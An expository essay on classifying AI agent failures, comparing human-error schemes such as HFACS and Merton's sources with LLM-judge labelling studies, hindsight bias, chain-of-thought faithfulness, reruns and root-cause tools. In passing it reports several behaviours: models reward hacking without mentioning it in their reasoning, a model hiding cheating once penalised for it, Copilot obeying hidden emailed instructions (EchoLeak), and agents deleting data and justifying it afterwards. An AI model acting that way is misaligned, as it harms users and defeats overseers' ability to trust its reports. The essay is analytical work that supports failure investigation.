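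Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) tested HFACS with 125 safety professionals from several industries, who had just finished a two-day course on it. Each sorted 95 causes of real accidents into the 19 categories. The researchers concluded that HFACS was reliable, both between people and when the same people repeated the task two weeks later.

Ergai's dissertation, which describes a test of the same design and size, gives the results for each category. On average, two coders chose the same level for 85% of the causes and the same category for 69%. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.79 for levels and 0.67 for categories, which is just high enough to support tentative conclusions.

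| Category of unsafe act | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Routine violation | 0.76 |
| Perceptual error | 0.72 |
| Exceptional violation | 0.63 |
| Skill-based error | 0.56 |
| Decision error | 0.46 |

The two categories that matter most for separating slips from mistakes had the two lowest levels of agreement. Decision error had the lowest of all 19 categories. Three of the four supervision categories also had poor agreement, at 0.49 to 0.53.

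These weak categories are also common. According to Ergai, skill-based errors are the most common category in most HFACS studies of unsafe acts, and decision errors are often second. When a study finds more of one than the other in an industry, some of the difference may come from how the coders labeled the errors.

### Where the coders split

The causes were single sentences, and Ergai published the share of coders who chose each category. The sentences below are paraphrased.

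| What the coders read | Most common label | Next most common |
|---|---|---|
| Housekeepers routinely use the executive pool in their breaks, against the rules | Routine violation, 95% | Decision error, 2% |
| An experienced worker forgot to purge a tank before cutting it | Skill-based error, 81% | Decision error, 18% |
| A mechanic selected the wrong procedure to fix a pump | Decision error, 66% | Skill-based error, 31% |
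| A nurse misread a blood pressure monitor | Perceptual error, 65% | Skill-based error, 33% |
| A ship's captain kept fishing despite a forecast of severe weather | Decision error, 40% | Supervisory violation, 22% |

Coders agreed about the housekeepers because the sentence included the rule, the breach and the habit that the label required. The sentence about the mechanic leaves out whether the mechanic thought about the problem, which would decide the label. Thinking about it and choosing badly would be a decision error, while reaching for the usual manual without thinking would be closer to a skill-based error.

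Ergai attributes these splits mainly to training. In HFACS, decision errors involve conscious thought and skill-based errors involve little or none, and some coders apparently hadn't learned to tell them apart. Better training might help, but coders still couldn't know a fact that the sentence omits. When 59 of the coders repeated the exercise after two weeks, they gave the same label to only about 63% of the causes they had first called decision errors.

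This task was easier than a real investigation because the researcher had already extracted each cause from its accident report. Each category also had five examples, whereas real accidents are spread much less evenly across the categories. Ergai cites a 2011 study in which air traffic controllers and human-factors specialists, who had taught themselves HFACS from a workbook, classified causes from 14 incident reports. On average, they chose the same category only about 35% of the time.

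### The dispute over the HFACS record

*Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, 2015) reviewed 14 papers published between 2001 and 2014. It found that most reported acceptable agreement, and that agreement was higher with more training, larger samples and fewer changes to the original scheme. Two of the three reviewers had developed HFACS, so it is worth checking how they counted.

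Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, objected to the count in a letter to the journal. He wrote that eight of the 14 papers had not specifically examined reliability, and that five of the other six had found the scheme unreliable. He accused the reviewers of misrepresenting three papers by O'Connor and co-workers on the more detailed military version of HFACS. The review listed these papers as finding the scheme reliable because overall agreement was acceptable, although they reported that agreement on individual causes was not.

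Overall agreement can be misleadingly high when a list of codes is long, because investigators agree on the many codes that obviously don't apply. If two investigators each pick three causes from a list of 100 codes and have none in common, they still agree that the other 94 codes don't apply, so their overall agreement is 94%. Kappa for this example is slightly below zero.

Cohen and colleagues replied that their review had found a range of results, "some acceptable, others not", and that differences in method could explain the discrepancies. They also pointed out that researchers had mostly used HFACS after an investigation, to group causes that others had already identified.

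Burnham is right that shared rejections shouldn't count as evidence that people agree on causes. His conclusion that the data don't support HFACS at all is harder to maintain for the original 19 categories, because he counts only the papers in the review, which leaves out the later study with 125 coders. Ergai's figures support the narrower criticism that people can apply some of the categories consistently, but not skill-based error or decision error.

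### The order of the tests

Many AI researchers use a language model to label failures because it can read thousands of them. A single model with fixed instructions may label them fairly consistently, but the share of failures that gets each label can still depend on an arbitrary choice.

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, set out to measure a failure he named Compositional Collapse, in which a model identifies a necessary part of a problem and later drops or misapplies it. Dropping it resembles a lapse. Twelve models solved mathematical word problems in eleven languages, and Claude Sonnet 5 acted as judge. These were reasoning problems, not agent runs, so the figures don't carry over directly to agents.

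For each wrong answer, the judge looked separately for evidence of collapse, "drift" (correct early steps followed by an error that spreads through the rest) and broken formatting. A program then checked these categories in a fixed order and assigned the first one with any evidence. Answers with no evidence for any of the three went into a residual category.

Of the 1,546 failures, 50.1% had evidence for more than one category, nearly always collapse and drift together. The program tested for collapse first, so collapse was the most common label in all twelve models. When Beesetty tested for drift first and changed nothing else, drift became the most common in eleven of them. Across all six orders, the share labelled collapse ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, and the share labelled drift from 14.9% to 64.7%.

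All of these results came from the same evidence. A reader who saw only one could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the models had a particular weakness. Beesetty withdrew the claim that collapse was the dominant failure and instead reported how many failures had any evidence of collapse, a figure that doesn't depend on the order.

### The judge's instructions

Beesetty then asked native speakers of all eleven languages to read 179 of the answers. They agreed almost perfectly with the judge on whether an answer was correct (kappa = 0.932). For the 142 answers they considered wrong, they also decided whether the model had identified a key detail and then dropped or misused it.

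| | Person: collapse | Person: not collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: collapse | 38 | 56 |
| Judge: not collapse | 14 | 34 |

The judge and the reviewers agreed on 72 answers, or 50.7%. By chance they would have agreed on 45.7%, so kappa was only 0.093.

People could apply the category fairly well, but the judge's labels differed from theirs. To test whether the category was too vague for anyone to apply, Beesetty had a different native speaker of each language label the same 142 answers. The two groups of people agreed with a kappa of 0.659 on the 121 answers that the new reviewers didn't mark as unclear.

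The judge and the people had different instructions. The judge's definition included details that the model had "noticed or invented", while the people's definition covered only noticing. The judge had to check every answer for every kind of failure, which may have made it more likely to report one, whereas the people answered a single yes-or-no question. The people also had a worked example, and the judge had to compare everything with the reference answer.

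Beesetty gave the same model the people's instructions word for word. On the 106 answers for which both gave a definite label, its agreement with the new reviewers rose from 0.147 to 0.636, nearly as high as the agreement between people. The experiment changed all the instructions at once, so it doesn't show which difference mattered most. All the people had also seen the same example, so part of their agreement may come from copying its pattern.

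Given the original instructions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced labels that agreed more with Claude's (0.348) than with the human reviewers' (0.090 or less). A researcher who checked one model's labels only against another's would therefore have overestimated how far people would accept them.

Some of the disagreement came from a fault in the test. One problem described puppies "with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese translations left out the spots. Models solved the problem as written, so their answer didn't match the reference. In 27 of the 32 cases, the judge concluded that the model had noticed a detail and dropped it. The two groups of people reached that conclusion in only 4 and 8 cases, and one reviewer volunteered that the question never mentioned spots. Disagreement between labellers can therefore help identify cases that somebody should reread.

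### Agreement on agents' failures

Studies of agents have had similar trouble with overlapping categories. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) sorted failures from research papers and from GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. Their scheme has 65 types of failure and also records who or what was responsible and at which stage the failure arose. In a pilot, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because some cases fell on the boundary between categories.

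The researchers then wrote rules for those boundaries. For example, choosing a bad tool while making a plan counts as a planning failure, while calling the right tool with malformed values counts as an execution failure. If a failure seems to belong to several stages, it gets the label of the stage where the evidence shows the defect began. Using the new rules, two people working independently reached agreement scores of 0.65 on the type of failure for GitHub cases and 0.72 for cases from papers.

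The distinction between planning and execution is similar to the one between mistakes and slips. Agreement on the stage was 0.69 for GitHub cases and 0.61 for cases from papers, so people can apply this kind of distinction fairly consistently when someone has defined it for them.

Li and colleagues also compared their main annotator's labels with a language model's. Agreement on the type of failure in GitHub cases was 0.81, well above the 0.65 between two people. This is another reason not to treat agreement with a model as agreement between people.

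Fewer categories don't guarantee better agreement. Luan and colleagues reduced MAST to four symptoms and had three annotators read each failed run and record one or more of them. The annotators' agreement on the main symptom was 0.62. A fourth annotator reviewed their work, and in 21% of the runs the final set of symptoms differed from the combined set that the first three had recorded.

The highest figure comes from *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which classified errors made by the automated judges that decide whether phone-operating agents have finished their tasks. Two people sorted 30 of these errors into seven categories and agreed on 29, for a kappa of 0.957.

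One likely reason is that the categories describe observable behaviour, although the researchers say borderline cases still involve subjective judgment. In one category, the judge relied too much on the last screenshot and missed evidence that the agent had completed the task earlier. In another, the judge overlooked a condition in the task, such as the word "nearest" in a request for a parking lot. A reader can check either label against the screenshots and the judge's written explanation.

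But there were only 30 cases, so one more disagreement would have lowered kappa by about 0.04. In each case, at least four of five judging methods had also been wrong, so the errors may have been unusually clear.

| Study | What people classified | Number of categories | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ergai | Causes of accidents, in single sentences | 19 | 0.67 |
| Beesetty | Wrong answers to word problems | 2 (collapse or not) | 0.659 |
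| Li and colleagues | Failures in agent systems | 65 | 0.65 and 0.72 |
| Luan and colleagues | Main symptom in failed agent runs | 4 | 0.62 |
| Wang and colleagues | Errors by judges of phone agents | 7 | 0.957 |

The figures are close, except in the last row, even though the number of categories varies widely. Agreement seems to depend more on whether the definition refers to something a reader can find in the record.

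### What to expect for slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Among the HFACS categories of unsafe act, coders agreed least on the two that cover slips, lapses and mistakes, which gives the human-error scheme a poor starting point. Coders had to judge how consciously a person had acted. That question has no clear meaning for an AI agent, so anyone who applies the scheme to agents needs a different one, which could be easier to check.

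If a slip is defined as a tool call that contradicts the decision the agent wrote immediately before it, two engineers should nearly always agree on whether a failure is a slip. They will agree less often when the agent considers several options in its reasoning and never states a decision, because each engineer has to infer what the agent intended.

To check for a lapse, the engineers could look at whether the forgotten instruction was still in the context window, if the harness keeps a copy of what the model received. That check doesn't cover an agent that loses its place in the task while the instruction is still there. Readers are likely to disagree about whether those cases are lapses or mistakes.

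Coders will probably agree less often on whether a mistake was rule-based or knowledge-based. An agent seldom states which rule it is following, and a plan that looks improvised to one reader may look like a familiar routine to another. HFACS results don't test this directly, because coders using HFACS don't have to separate the two kinds of mistake.

Raters in Ergai's study agreed fairly well on violations, but many of the sentences they classified said outright that the act was against the rules. An agent's trace often shows the rule and the act without showing that the agent connected them. Engineers would probably agree more if they recorded separately whether the act broke a written rule and whether the agent's reasoning acknowledged the rule beforehand.

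Because of the order of Reason's questions, a failure with both a bad plan and a faulty call counts as a slip. People will agree more often if they all ask the questions in that order, but the share of slips will partly reflect the order, as the share of collapses did in Beesetty's first results.

### What to expect for Merton's sources

None of these studies asked anyone to apply Merton's sources, so any prediction of how consistently people would apply them has to rest on how the other schemes performed. The main obstacle to consistent labelling is that Merton meant the sources as factors that act together, so one failure can fit several. Half the failures in Beesetty's study fitted more than one category, even though he had intended the categories to be distinct.

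An investigator could label the PocketOS deletion as ignorance, error or immediacy of interest, depending on which of Merton's sources they consider first. Merton gives no order for considering them, so two careful investigators could both read the trace correctly and still choose different labels.

Merton's broad category of error would also inflate raw agreement. In the MAST mapping, 75% of the labels fell under error. Two investigators who assigned labels at random in the mapping's proportions would agree on about 60% of failures under Merton's scheme, but only about 25% under the human-error scheme, which spreads labels more evenly. If investigators agreed on 80% of failures under both schemes, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.5 for Merton's scheme and 0.73 for the human-error scheme.

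An investigator could avoid the problem of order by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each source, which is also more faithful to Merton. Each question would need to be defined in terms of the trace, for example by asking whether any text available to the agent contained the missing fact. Beesetty's experiment gives some reason to think people could agree on the answers, since they agreed fairly well on a subtle category once they had a short definition, an example and a single question to answer.

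Asking separate questions would not solve the problem Burnham identified. Basic values and self-defeating predictions would rarely apply to an agent's failure, so two investigators could both answer "no" nearly every time and still disagree about every case where either answered "yes".

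## Why is each scheme hard to apply after the event?

Most labels in both schemes depend on what the agent foresaw, intended or overlooked before it acted, but an investigator starts with the outcome, such as a missing file or an empty database, and has to infer the rest. Two investigators can therefore agree on a label and both be wrong. Merton knew that this inference was difficult even with people, and in his 1936 article he warned of two pitfalls before listing any sources of unanticipated consequences.

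### Merton's two pitfalls

One pitfall is misjudging what caused an outcome. Merton asks how far Prohibition was responsible for the spread of organised crime in the United States. Organised crime spread while alcohol was illegal, but so much else changed in those years that the timing is weak evidence of cause. Merton thinks analysts have to solve this problem separately in each case.

Developers can struggle to identify the cause of a failure in their own models. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues report that the cause was not obvious to OpenAI. The update combined several changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, and the company wrote only that together they "may have played a part".

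Suppose the bookkeeper's program at the charity with the 400 files stops working the morning after the agent tidied the folder. If the program's maker also released an update overnight, the update alone may have caused the breakdown, in which case there is no agent failure to classify.

The other pitfall is that people often explain their purpose only after they know the outcome. In Merton's example, a horse throws its rider, who then declares that he was simply dismounting. If we believe him, the fall was not an unanticipated consequence. Merton tests a stated purpose by asking whether it makes sense given the action, the situation and whatever else we know about the person.

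That test catches the rider, but it is a weak check on a language model, which can produce a sensible purpose for almost anything. Suppose the charity's agent deletes the only recordings of the trustees' meetings and reports that it did so to save storage space. If nobody had asked for more space, and storage doesn't appear in the trace until after the deletion, the agent may be in the rider's position even though its explanation makes sense. An investigator should therefore take the purpose from text written before the action, such as the manager's instruction or the agent's plan.

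### Why ignorance always seems to fit

Merton also criticised writers who explained every unforeseen result by ignorance. They argued that people would have foreseen the result if they had known enough. But "enough" here means "enough to foresee it", so the argument is a tautology and does not explain any of these results.

An investigator can make the same mistake by writing that an agent "did not know enough about the hosting company's system". The label "ignorance" is informative only if the investigator names the missing fact and shows that the agent did not have it. Ideally, they would also show that the agent acts differently when it has the fact. If the charity's agent reads that the bookkeeper's program needs the invoices and moves them anyway, ignorance explains at most part of the failure.

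Merton's other categories also require evidence of what people foresaw or could have foreseen. For a wrong forecast, which he counts as error, the investigator must show that the agent considered the result and misjudged it. For immediacy of interest and basic values, the investigator must show that the agent could have foreseen the result but never considered it. Chance depends on what other people could have predicted, and self-defeating prediction depends on what they did predict.

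Error in execution is easier to establish than the other sources, because an investigator can compare a tool call with the plan without knowing what the agent expected to happen next. Immediacy is probably the hardest, because the investigator has to show that a consideration played no part in the agent's decision.

### Identical actions with different labels

The human-error scheme depends more on intention than on foresight, and intention is no easier to observe. A command that deletes budget (1).xlsx looks the same whether the agent meant to delete the other spreadsheet (a slip) or wrongly judged this one to be a duplicate (a mistake). Norman addressed this problem by asking people what they had been thinking.

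In the early 1990s, the Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel objected to schemes that mix the observable features of errors with their causes in one list. He proposed separating them, using two terms from biology. An error's "phenotype" is what an observer can see, such as somebody acting too early or too late, leaving out a step, repeating one, or acting on the wrong object. Its "genotype" is the cause, which the observer has to infer.

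Slips, lapses and mistakes all have to be inferred from behaviour. MAST's category for repeating a finished step describes visible behaviour, which is why its place in the human-error scheme was so doubtful.

In the charity case, an investigator could record "wrong object: deleted budget (1).xlsx" as an established fact and "slip" as a hypothesis, with the evidence for it. If later evidence shows that the agent chose that file deliberately, only the second entry has to change.

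### Hindsight

An investigator who knows how a run ended will also find it hard to judge what anyone could have foreseen. Psychologists now call this hindsight bias, and *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975) reports three experiments on it.

In the first, students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each description came with four possible outcomes. One group was not told what had happened. Four other groups were each told that a different outcome had occurred, so three of them received false information. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description.

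Fischhoff used four events, two of them twice with different students, which gave 24 comparisons. In all 24, people who had heard that an outcome happened rated it as more likely than people who had heard no outcome, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one group, students who had heard no outcome put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who had heard that the British won put it at 57.2%.

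The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed that the British had won gave much more weight to the statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" than students who believed that the Gurkhas had won.

In the second experiment, 80 students heard an outcome but had to answer as if they had not. Hearing it still raised their estimates by an average of 9.2 points. In the third, 94 students estimated what other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who knew it themselves gave estimates 8.7 points higher. The third experiment is the closest to an investigator's job, which is to judge what somebody else could have foreseen.

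FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the work and two failures. The successful study repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a medium-sized effect. The failures are a reason not to expect a bias of exactly ten points, but researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings over fifty years. Warning people about the bias seems to help little.

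Hindsight bias can change a label under either scheme. Under Merton's, it can lead an investigator to label ignorance as error, because a fact the agent would have had to look for seems obvious once the database is gone. Under the human-error scheme, it can lead an investigator who feels that the agent must have known the rule applied to label a mistake as a violation.

Fischhoff's design suggests a partial remedy. The charity could give readers only the part of the trace before the deletion and ask them what is likely to go wrong next. If several readers see no danger, the investigator should hesitate to write that the agent overlooked an obvious one. This test measures what a person could foresee from the trace, which may differ from what the model could.

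The assumption that a great harm must come from a great blunder, which Reason calls "false symmetry", also makes errors harder to classify after the event. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* links it to the belief that bad things happen to bad people, and argues that the best people can make the worst errors because they often try new techniques or supervise several jobs at once. Reason also notes that organisations collect detailed information about accidents but very little about the far more common occasions when somebody only strays close to a limit. Most of what investigators know about human error therefore comes from cases that ended badly, where hindsight is strongest.

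Investigators of agent failures can avoid this problem, because a harness can record a harmless run in as much detail as a disastrous one. If the charity's agent skipped comparing the files in 50 runs and lost a needed file in one of them, it made the same kind of error 50 times. An investigator who reads only the bad run will probably judge the error more severely than one who reads all 50.

### Confessions written afterwards

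An investigator can ask the agent to explain its error, as Norman asked people. The answer may read like testimony, as the PocketOS confession did, but it is newly generated text. The harness adds the question to whatever remains of the run, and the model continues from there, with no separate memory of having made the decision. The network processes the earlier text again as it answers, so its account may reflect whatever produced the deletion, but it may equally be what any reader of the trace would guess.

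An engineer could test how much an agent's confession adds to the trace by giving the same trace to an unrelated model and asking it to explain the deletion in the first person. If that model writes much the same confession, the agent's own confession is no better evidence of the cause than the opinion of someone who has read the trace.

The investigator's wording can also supply a conclusion that the investigator was supposed to reach, so that the agent's answer starts from it. "Why did you ignore the rule?" presupposes that the agent was aware of the rule, and "You have destroyed our data" states the outcome before the agent has said what it intended.

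A model's account of an error also depends on whose error it appears to be. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a 2026 experiment in which researchers took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory file. Models then explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. If models are that much less likely to correct a claim because it appears to be their own, a model's review of its own run is poor evidence that the run contained no error.

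### What a reasoning trace can establish

Reasoning that the model wrote before the action is better evidence than its later account of the failure, because the outcome cannot have influenced the earlier reasoning. But that reasoning may leave out what led to the action.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer to the hinted one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's mentioned it 39% of the time. The researchers also trained models on tasks that offered an illegitimate way to score points. The models learned to use it almost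 every time, but in most of the tasks their reasoning mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

Those models are old, and an answer to a quiz is a much simpler decision than a step in a long agent run. Still, the result affects how much an investigator can conclude from silence. Suppose the investigator thinks it equally likely that an agent did or did not consider a harm, and that the model writes down a quarter of the considerations it takes into account. If the trace doesn't mention the harm, the chance that the agent considered it falls only from 50% to 43%:

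0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.43

A remark in the trace is much stronger evidence than the absence of one. If the model wrote "this may be the live database" before the deletion, the danger was at least mentioned in the text it then acted on. Investigators can therefore identify violations and foreseen harms from something in the trace, but they have to infer immediacy of interest and some kinds of ignorance from what is missing.

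Training can also remove the evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite 2025 work in which researchers penalised a model for reasoning about how to cheat. Strong penalties of this kind can lead a model to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning. An investigator who finds nothing suspicious in a trace should therefore ask whether the developer rewarded or penalised the model for the content of its reasoning during training.

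More recent results are mixed. In Wang's 2026 poker study, Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always made the move it had just stated, so an explicit decision can be a good guide to the next action even if the reasons given for it are not. This helps to identify slips. But a reader cannot tell a violation from a mistake using the silent traces from many of AISI's cheating runs.

### Running the failure again

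Engineers can sometimes return an agent to the moment before a failure, which is impossible with a ship's captain after an accident. They restore a saved state, change part of the text that the model had, and watch what happens. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish four kinds of change. The examples in the table are invented.

| Change to the agent's history | Example at the charity | What the rerun tests |
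|---|---|---|
| Correct an error in it | Replace the agent's false note that the two spreadsheets are identical | Whether the earlier error led to the deletion |
| Attribute the same words to another source | Present the agent's own guess as a message from the manager | Whether the agent trusted the guess because of where it came from |
| Substitute neutral text of the same length | Replace a long list of files with an equally long one that contains nothing relevant | Whether the length of the history was enough to cause the trouble |
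| Insert an error where there was none | Add the false note to a run that went well | Whether the note is enough to produce a deletion |

The history can greatly affect an agent's behavior. In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, agents played a game in which each player could cooperate or act selfishly. When researchers replaced most of the record of past rounds with invented cooperative rounds, one model's cooperation rate rose from 6.9% to 97.4%. The effect was smaller for weaker models.

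An engineer could test several of the labels in this reference by rerunning the agent. The engineer can restore a lost instruction to test for a lapse, supply a missing fact to test for ignorance, or add a request to consider side effects to test for immediacy. To tell a slip from a mistake, the engineer could restart the agent just before the faulty call and have it write the call many times. If it nearly always names the right file, the original call was probably a slip, but if it keeps choosing the same wrong file, the plan is more likely at fault.

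Chance limits what any of this proves. Because a model's output varies from run to run, a single rerun means little. Suppose the agent deletes the spreadsheet in 14 of 20 reruns without the auditors' rule and in 3 of 20 with it. The rule clearly matters, but the original deletion could still have been one of those that happen anyway. If restoring the rule never provokes a deletion, the chance that the missing rule made the difference in the original run is about 79%:

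1 − 0.15 / 0.70 = 0.79

With only 20 reruns on each side, that figure is itself rough.

A restored copy can also differ from the original without anyone noticing. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's tests, apparently perfect copies often continued differently from the original run, yet five copies of each state agreed with one another in all 24 cases. An engineer who compared the copies only with each other would have concluded that the restoration was exact. The final score was also the same every time, so it would not have revealed the problem. Engineers can catch such differences by also running the unaltered history and comparing the result with the original run. A company that reaches a model over the internet and cannot control its randomness may have to settle for showing that the original failure recurs at a similar rate.

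Sometimes the error has already changed the agent's environment. If the engineer corrects the agent's history but leaves the spreadsheet deleted, the folder won't match the history. That rerun would be a poor test of the original error, so the engineer has to go back to a point before the deletion and restore the folder as well.

Without an experiment, a pattern in failures can mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp looked at 9,199 runs from a safety test in which the agent had acted on harmful instructions in outside material. The instructions had arrived in a reply from an online service in 84.9% of these runs, but the test's designers had used service replies in 84.6% of the tasks that Pakhomov and Nijkamp could label. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of an unsafe action were 1.15 times as high for service replies, with a plausible range from 0.63 to 2.02. The data therefore give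 no good reason to think that service replies are more dangerous than local files.

Few researchers restore a working state partway through a run and continue the same agent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two AI coders review 41 papers on agent failures. One coder found a single paper that did this, and the other found three.

*CARE* (2026), a method for improving customer-service agents, uses reruns where feasible, varying the model, its instructions and its tools separately. It labels a failure "multi-cause or unknown" when it cannot isolate the cause. Without that label, an engineer might blame the model for a broken tool and train it on that basis. The model would then learn to work around the fault, and nobody would repair the tool. Neither Merton's list nor the human-error scheme has such a label, and anyone who adapts them for agents should add one.

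### Readings of the model's internal activity

Researchers use interpretability tools to look for the cause of a failure inside the network. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same behaviour can have different internal causes. For example, a model may give too little weight to a relevant word or too much to an irrelevant one.

Their method starts from the first token at which a run goes wrong. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Tan and colleagues take the score of the wrong token, subtract the score of a correct alternative, and trace the difference back through the network's layers to the words in the input:

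difference = logit(wrong token) − logit(correct token)

The resulting map shows which words pushed the model towards the error and which pushed it away. The analysis included only cases where the difference was greater than 1, meaning the model favoured the wrong token by odds of at least 2.7 to 1. Replacing the wrong token with the correct one also had to make the run recover.

Most failures did not meet these conditions. Of 300 failures on GAIA2, a set of agent tasks with inputs averaging about 12,000 tokens, only 17.0% yielded a usable pair of tokens. The highest share was 40.7%, for mathematics problems. The models were also small, with fewer than 8 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues conclude that the method is informative for some failures but not all.

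Examining individual tokens seems better suited to slips than to mistakes. If an agent names the wrong file, the token to examine and its alternative are both obvious. A bad plan may develop over several paragraphs without any single token whose replacement would have prevented it.

Other tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this approach was proving workable and that the company already used it in some monitoring. But the team did not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An investigator should probably treat the tools' output as a lead to check against the trace or a rerun.

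### The records that each label needs

Ezell and colleagues ask which records would let an investigator tell the causes of an incident apart. They divide these causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, training methods, standing instructions and harness. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent did given these factors, and they are the causes closest to the incident.

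One scheme sorts cognitive errors by four functions, which an agent performs in order and then repeats. Each function has an observable flaw. The scheme's example is a coding assistant that adds a payment service to a website.

| Function | The flaw | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent fails to detect an input or give it enough attention | It overlooks an existing part of the code and plans to build a duplicate |
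| Understanding | It fails to see what an input means for the task | It doesn't realise that subscriptions require automatic repeat billing |
| Decision-making | It fails to weigh and select options properly | It builds its own form for card details when a safer one is available |
| Action execution | It carries out the actions badly | It leaves out the code that should handle errors |

This scheme is easier to apply after the event than either of the older ones, because an investigator can often point to the input that the agent overlooked or the option that it chose. But it is less detailed. It doesn't separate mistakes from violations among bad decisions, or slips, lapses and deliberate shortcuts among omissions during execution.

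Ezell and colleagues then list the records that bear on each group of causes.

| Record | Groups of causes it helps to identify |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions from the developer, logs from the harness, system documentation and records of changes | System factors |
| The user's prompts, outside information such as web pages, details of the tools and their errors | Contextual factors |
| Reasoning traces, the model's responses and actions, times and identifiers | All three |
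| Settings such as the model version and random seed, and access to the model | All three, mainly by allowing a reconstruction |

Apart from a reconstruction, an investigator of a cognitive error has little more than the agent's reasoning trace and the record of its actions. If the developer withholds the trace, or the trace does not accurately reflect the agent's reasoning, the investigator can rely only on the record of actions.

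Public registers rarely hold even these records. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's register take their cases mostly from news reports, and companies seldom publish a user's prompts or a model's reasoning. Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report include the exact version of the model and system, a description of the tools, and any parts of the log that aren't sensitive. They also recommend that developers keep the rest and show it to investigators on request, along with a record of what changed between versions.

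An investigator who learns of a failure two months later may also find that the evidence no longer exists. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when a user had broken its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI had also agreed to store nothing for some approved customers.

EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is an example of what happens without these records. Copilot is an assistant that can read a company's email and documents. Security researchers found that an attacker could make Copilot reveal confidential information by sending an email with hidden instructions, without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the weakness after the researchers reported it.

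Ezell and colleagues could establish part of the explanation from public information. The system factors were the harness's failures to filter the malicious email and to stop the confidential information from leaving. The email in the inbox was a contextual factor. They could not determine which cognitive error occurred. Copilot may not have distinguished the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway.

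Under the human-error scheme, the first would be a mistake, and the second would be closer to a violation if Copilot had instructions not to obey such commands. Under Merton's scheme, the first could be ignorance or error, while the second might fall outside his list because Copilot could have foreseen the harm. To decide, an investigator would need the email, the model's intermediate prompts and outputs, and its reasoning about the hidden instructions. They would also need Microsoft's documentation of its defences and the repair to judge whether the repair was adequate.

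### Finding the decisive step automatically

Even with complete records, somebody has to find the step at which the run went wrong. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that a run may contain hundreds of steps, that people are slow and inconsistent at searching them by hand, and that the right answer may depend on expert knowledge of the task. Researchers have therefore built programs to find the step.

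*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a step as a decisive error if replacing it with a correct one and letting the agents continue turns the failure into a success. The root cause is the earliest such step. To find it, their program passes the trace through a language model, records the model's internal activity at each step, and learns from labelled examples how the activity at a root cause differs from that at other steps.

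The table gives the share of runs in which each method selected exactly the annotated step.

| Failed runs | Random choice | GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step | *ReCast* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, algorithm-generated | 16.4% | 32.0% | 45.4% |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | 5.8% | 19.0% | 33.3% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 12.6% | 29.4% | 35.7% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 5.9% | 15.9% | 27.0% |
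| Who&When Pro | 25.7% | 63.6% | 91.4% |

The last row differs from the others because researchers planted the errors in Who&When Pro, while the agents in the other rows failed on their own. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap with a much simpler program that compares the words and parts of words in each step. The program located 90.9% of the planted errors but only 27.1% of the natural errors in TraceElephant.

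Some of the gap arises because the runs differ in length. By Duan and colleagues' counts, a run has about 6 candidate steps on average in Who&When Pro and about 27 in TraceElephant, so even a random choice does better on the planted errors. The two programs were also trained on far more examples from Who&When Pro. But GPT-5.6 Luna had no special training for any of these tests, and it too did much better on planted errors. A program's score on planted errors is therefore a poor guide to how well it would do on a real incident.

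The reference labels may also be wrong. A program that correctly attributed the crashed Who&When runs to the content filter would lose points, because the dataset's labels nearly always list an agent as the cause.

Duan and colleagues also tested how much of a trace a program should use to name the type of error. Their program got the agent, the step and the type all correct in 77.5% of the planted cases when it named the type from the text of the selected step, and in 69.3% when it used the whole trace. They suggest that the later text mixes the original error with its consequences. A human reader of a full trace also has to separate the two, but this result is not evidence of hindsight bias, because the program only weighs words and a few details of each step.

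For now, these programs are more useful for listing the steps that may have caused a failure than for identifying the one that did. On the Captain-Agent runs, the annotated step was among *ReCast*'s first five choices 78% of the time. An engineer could restart the run from each of those five steps and see which correction prevents the failure.
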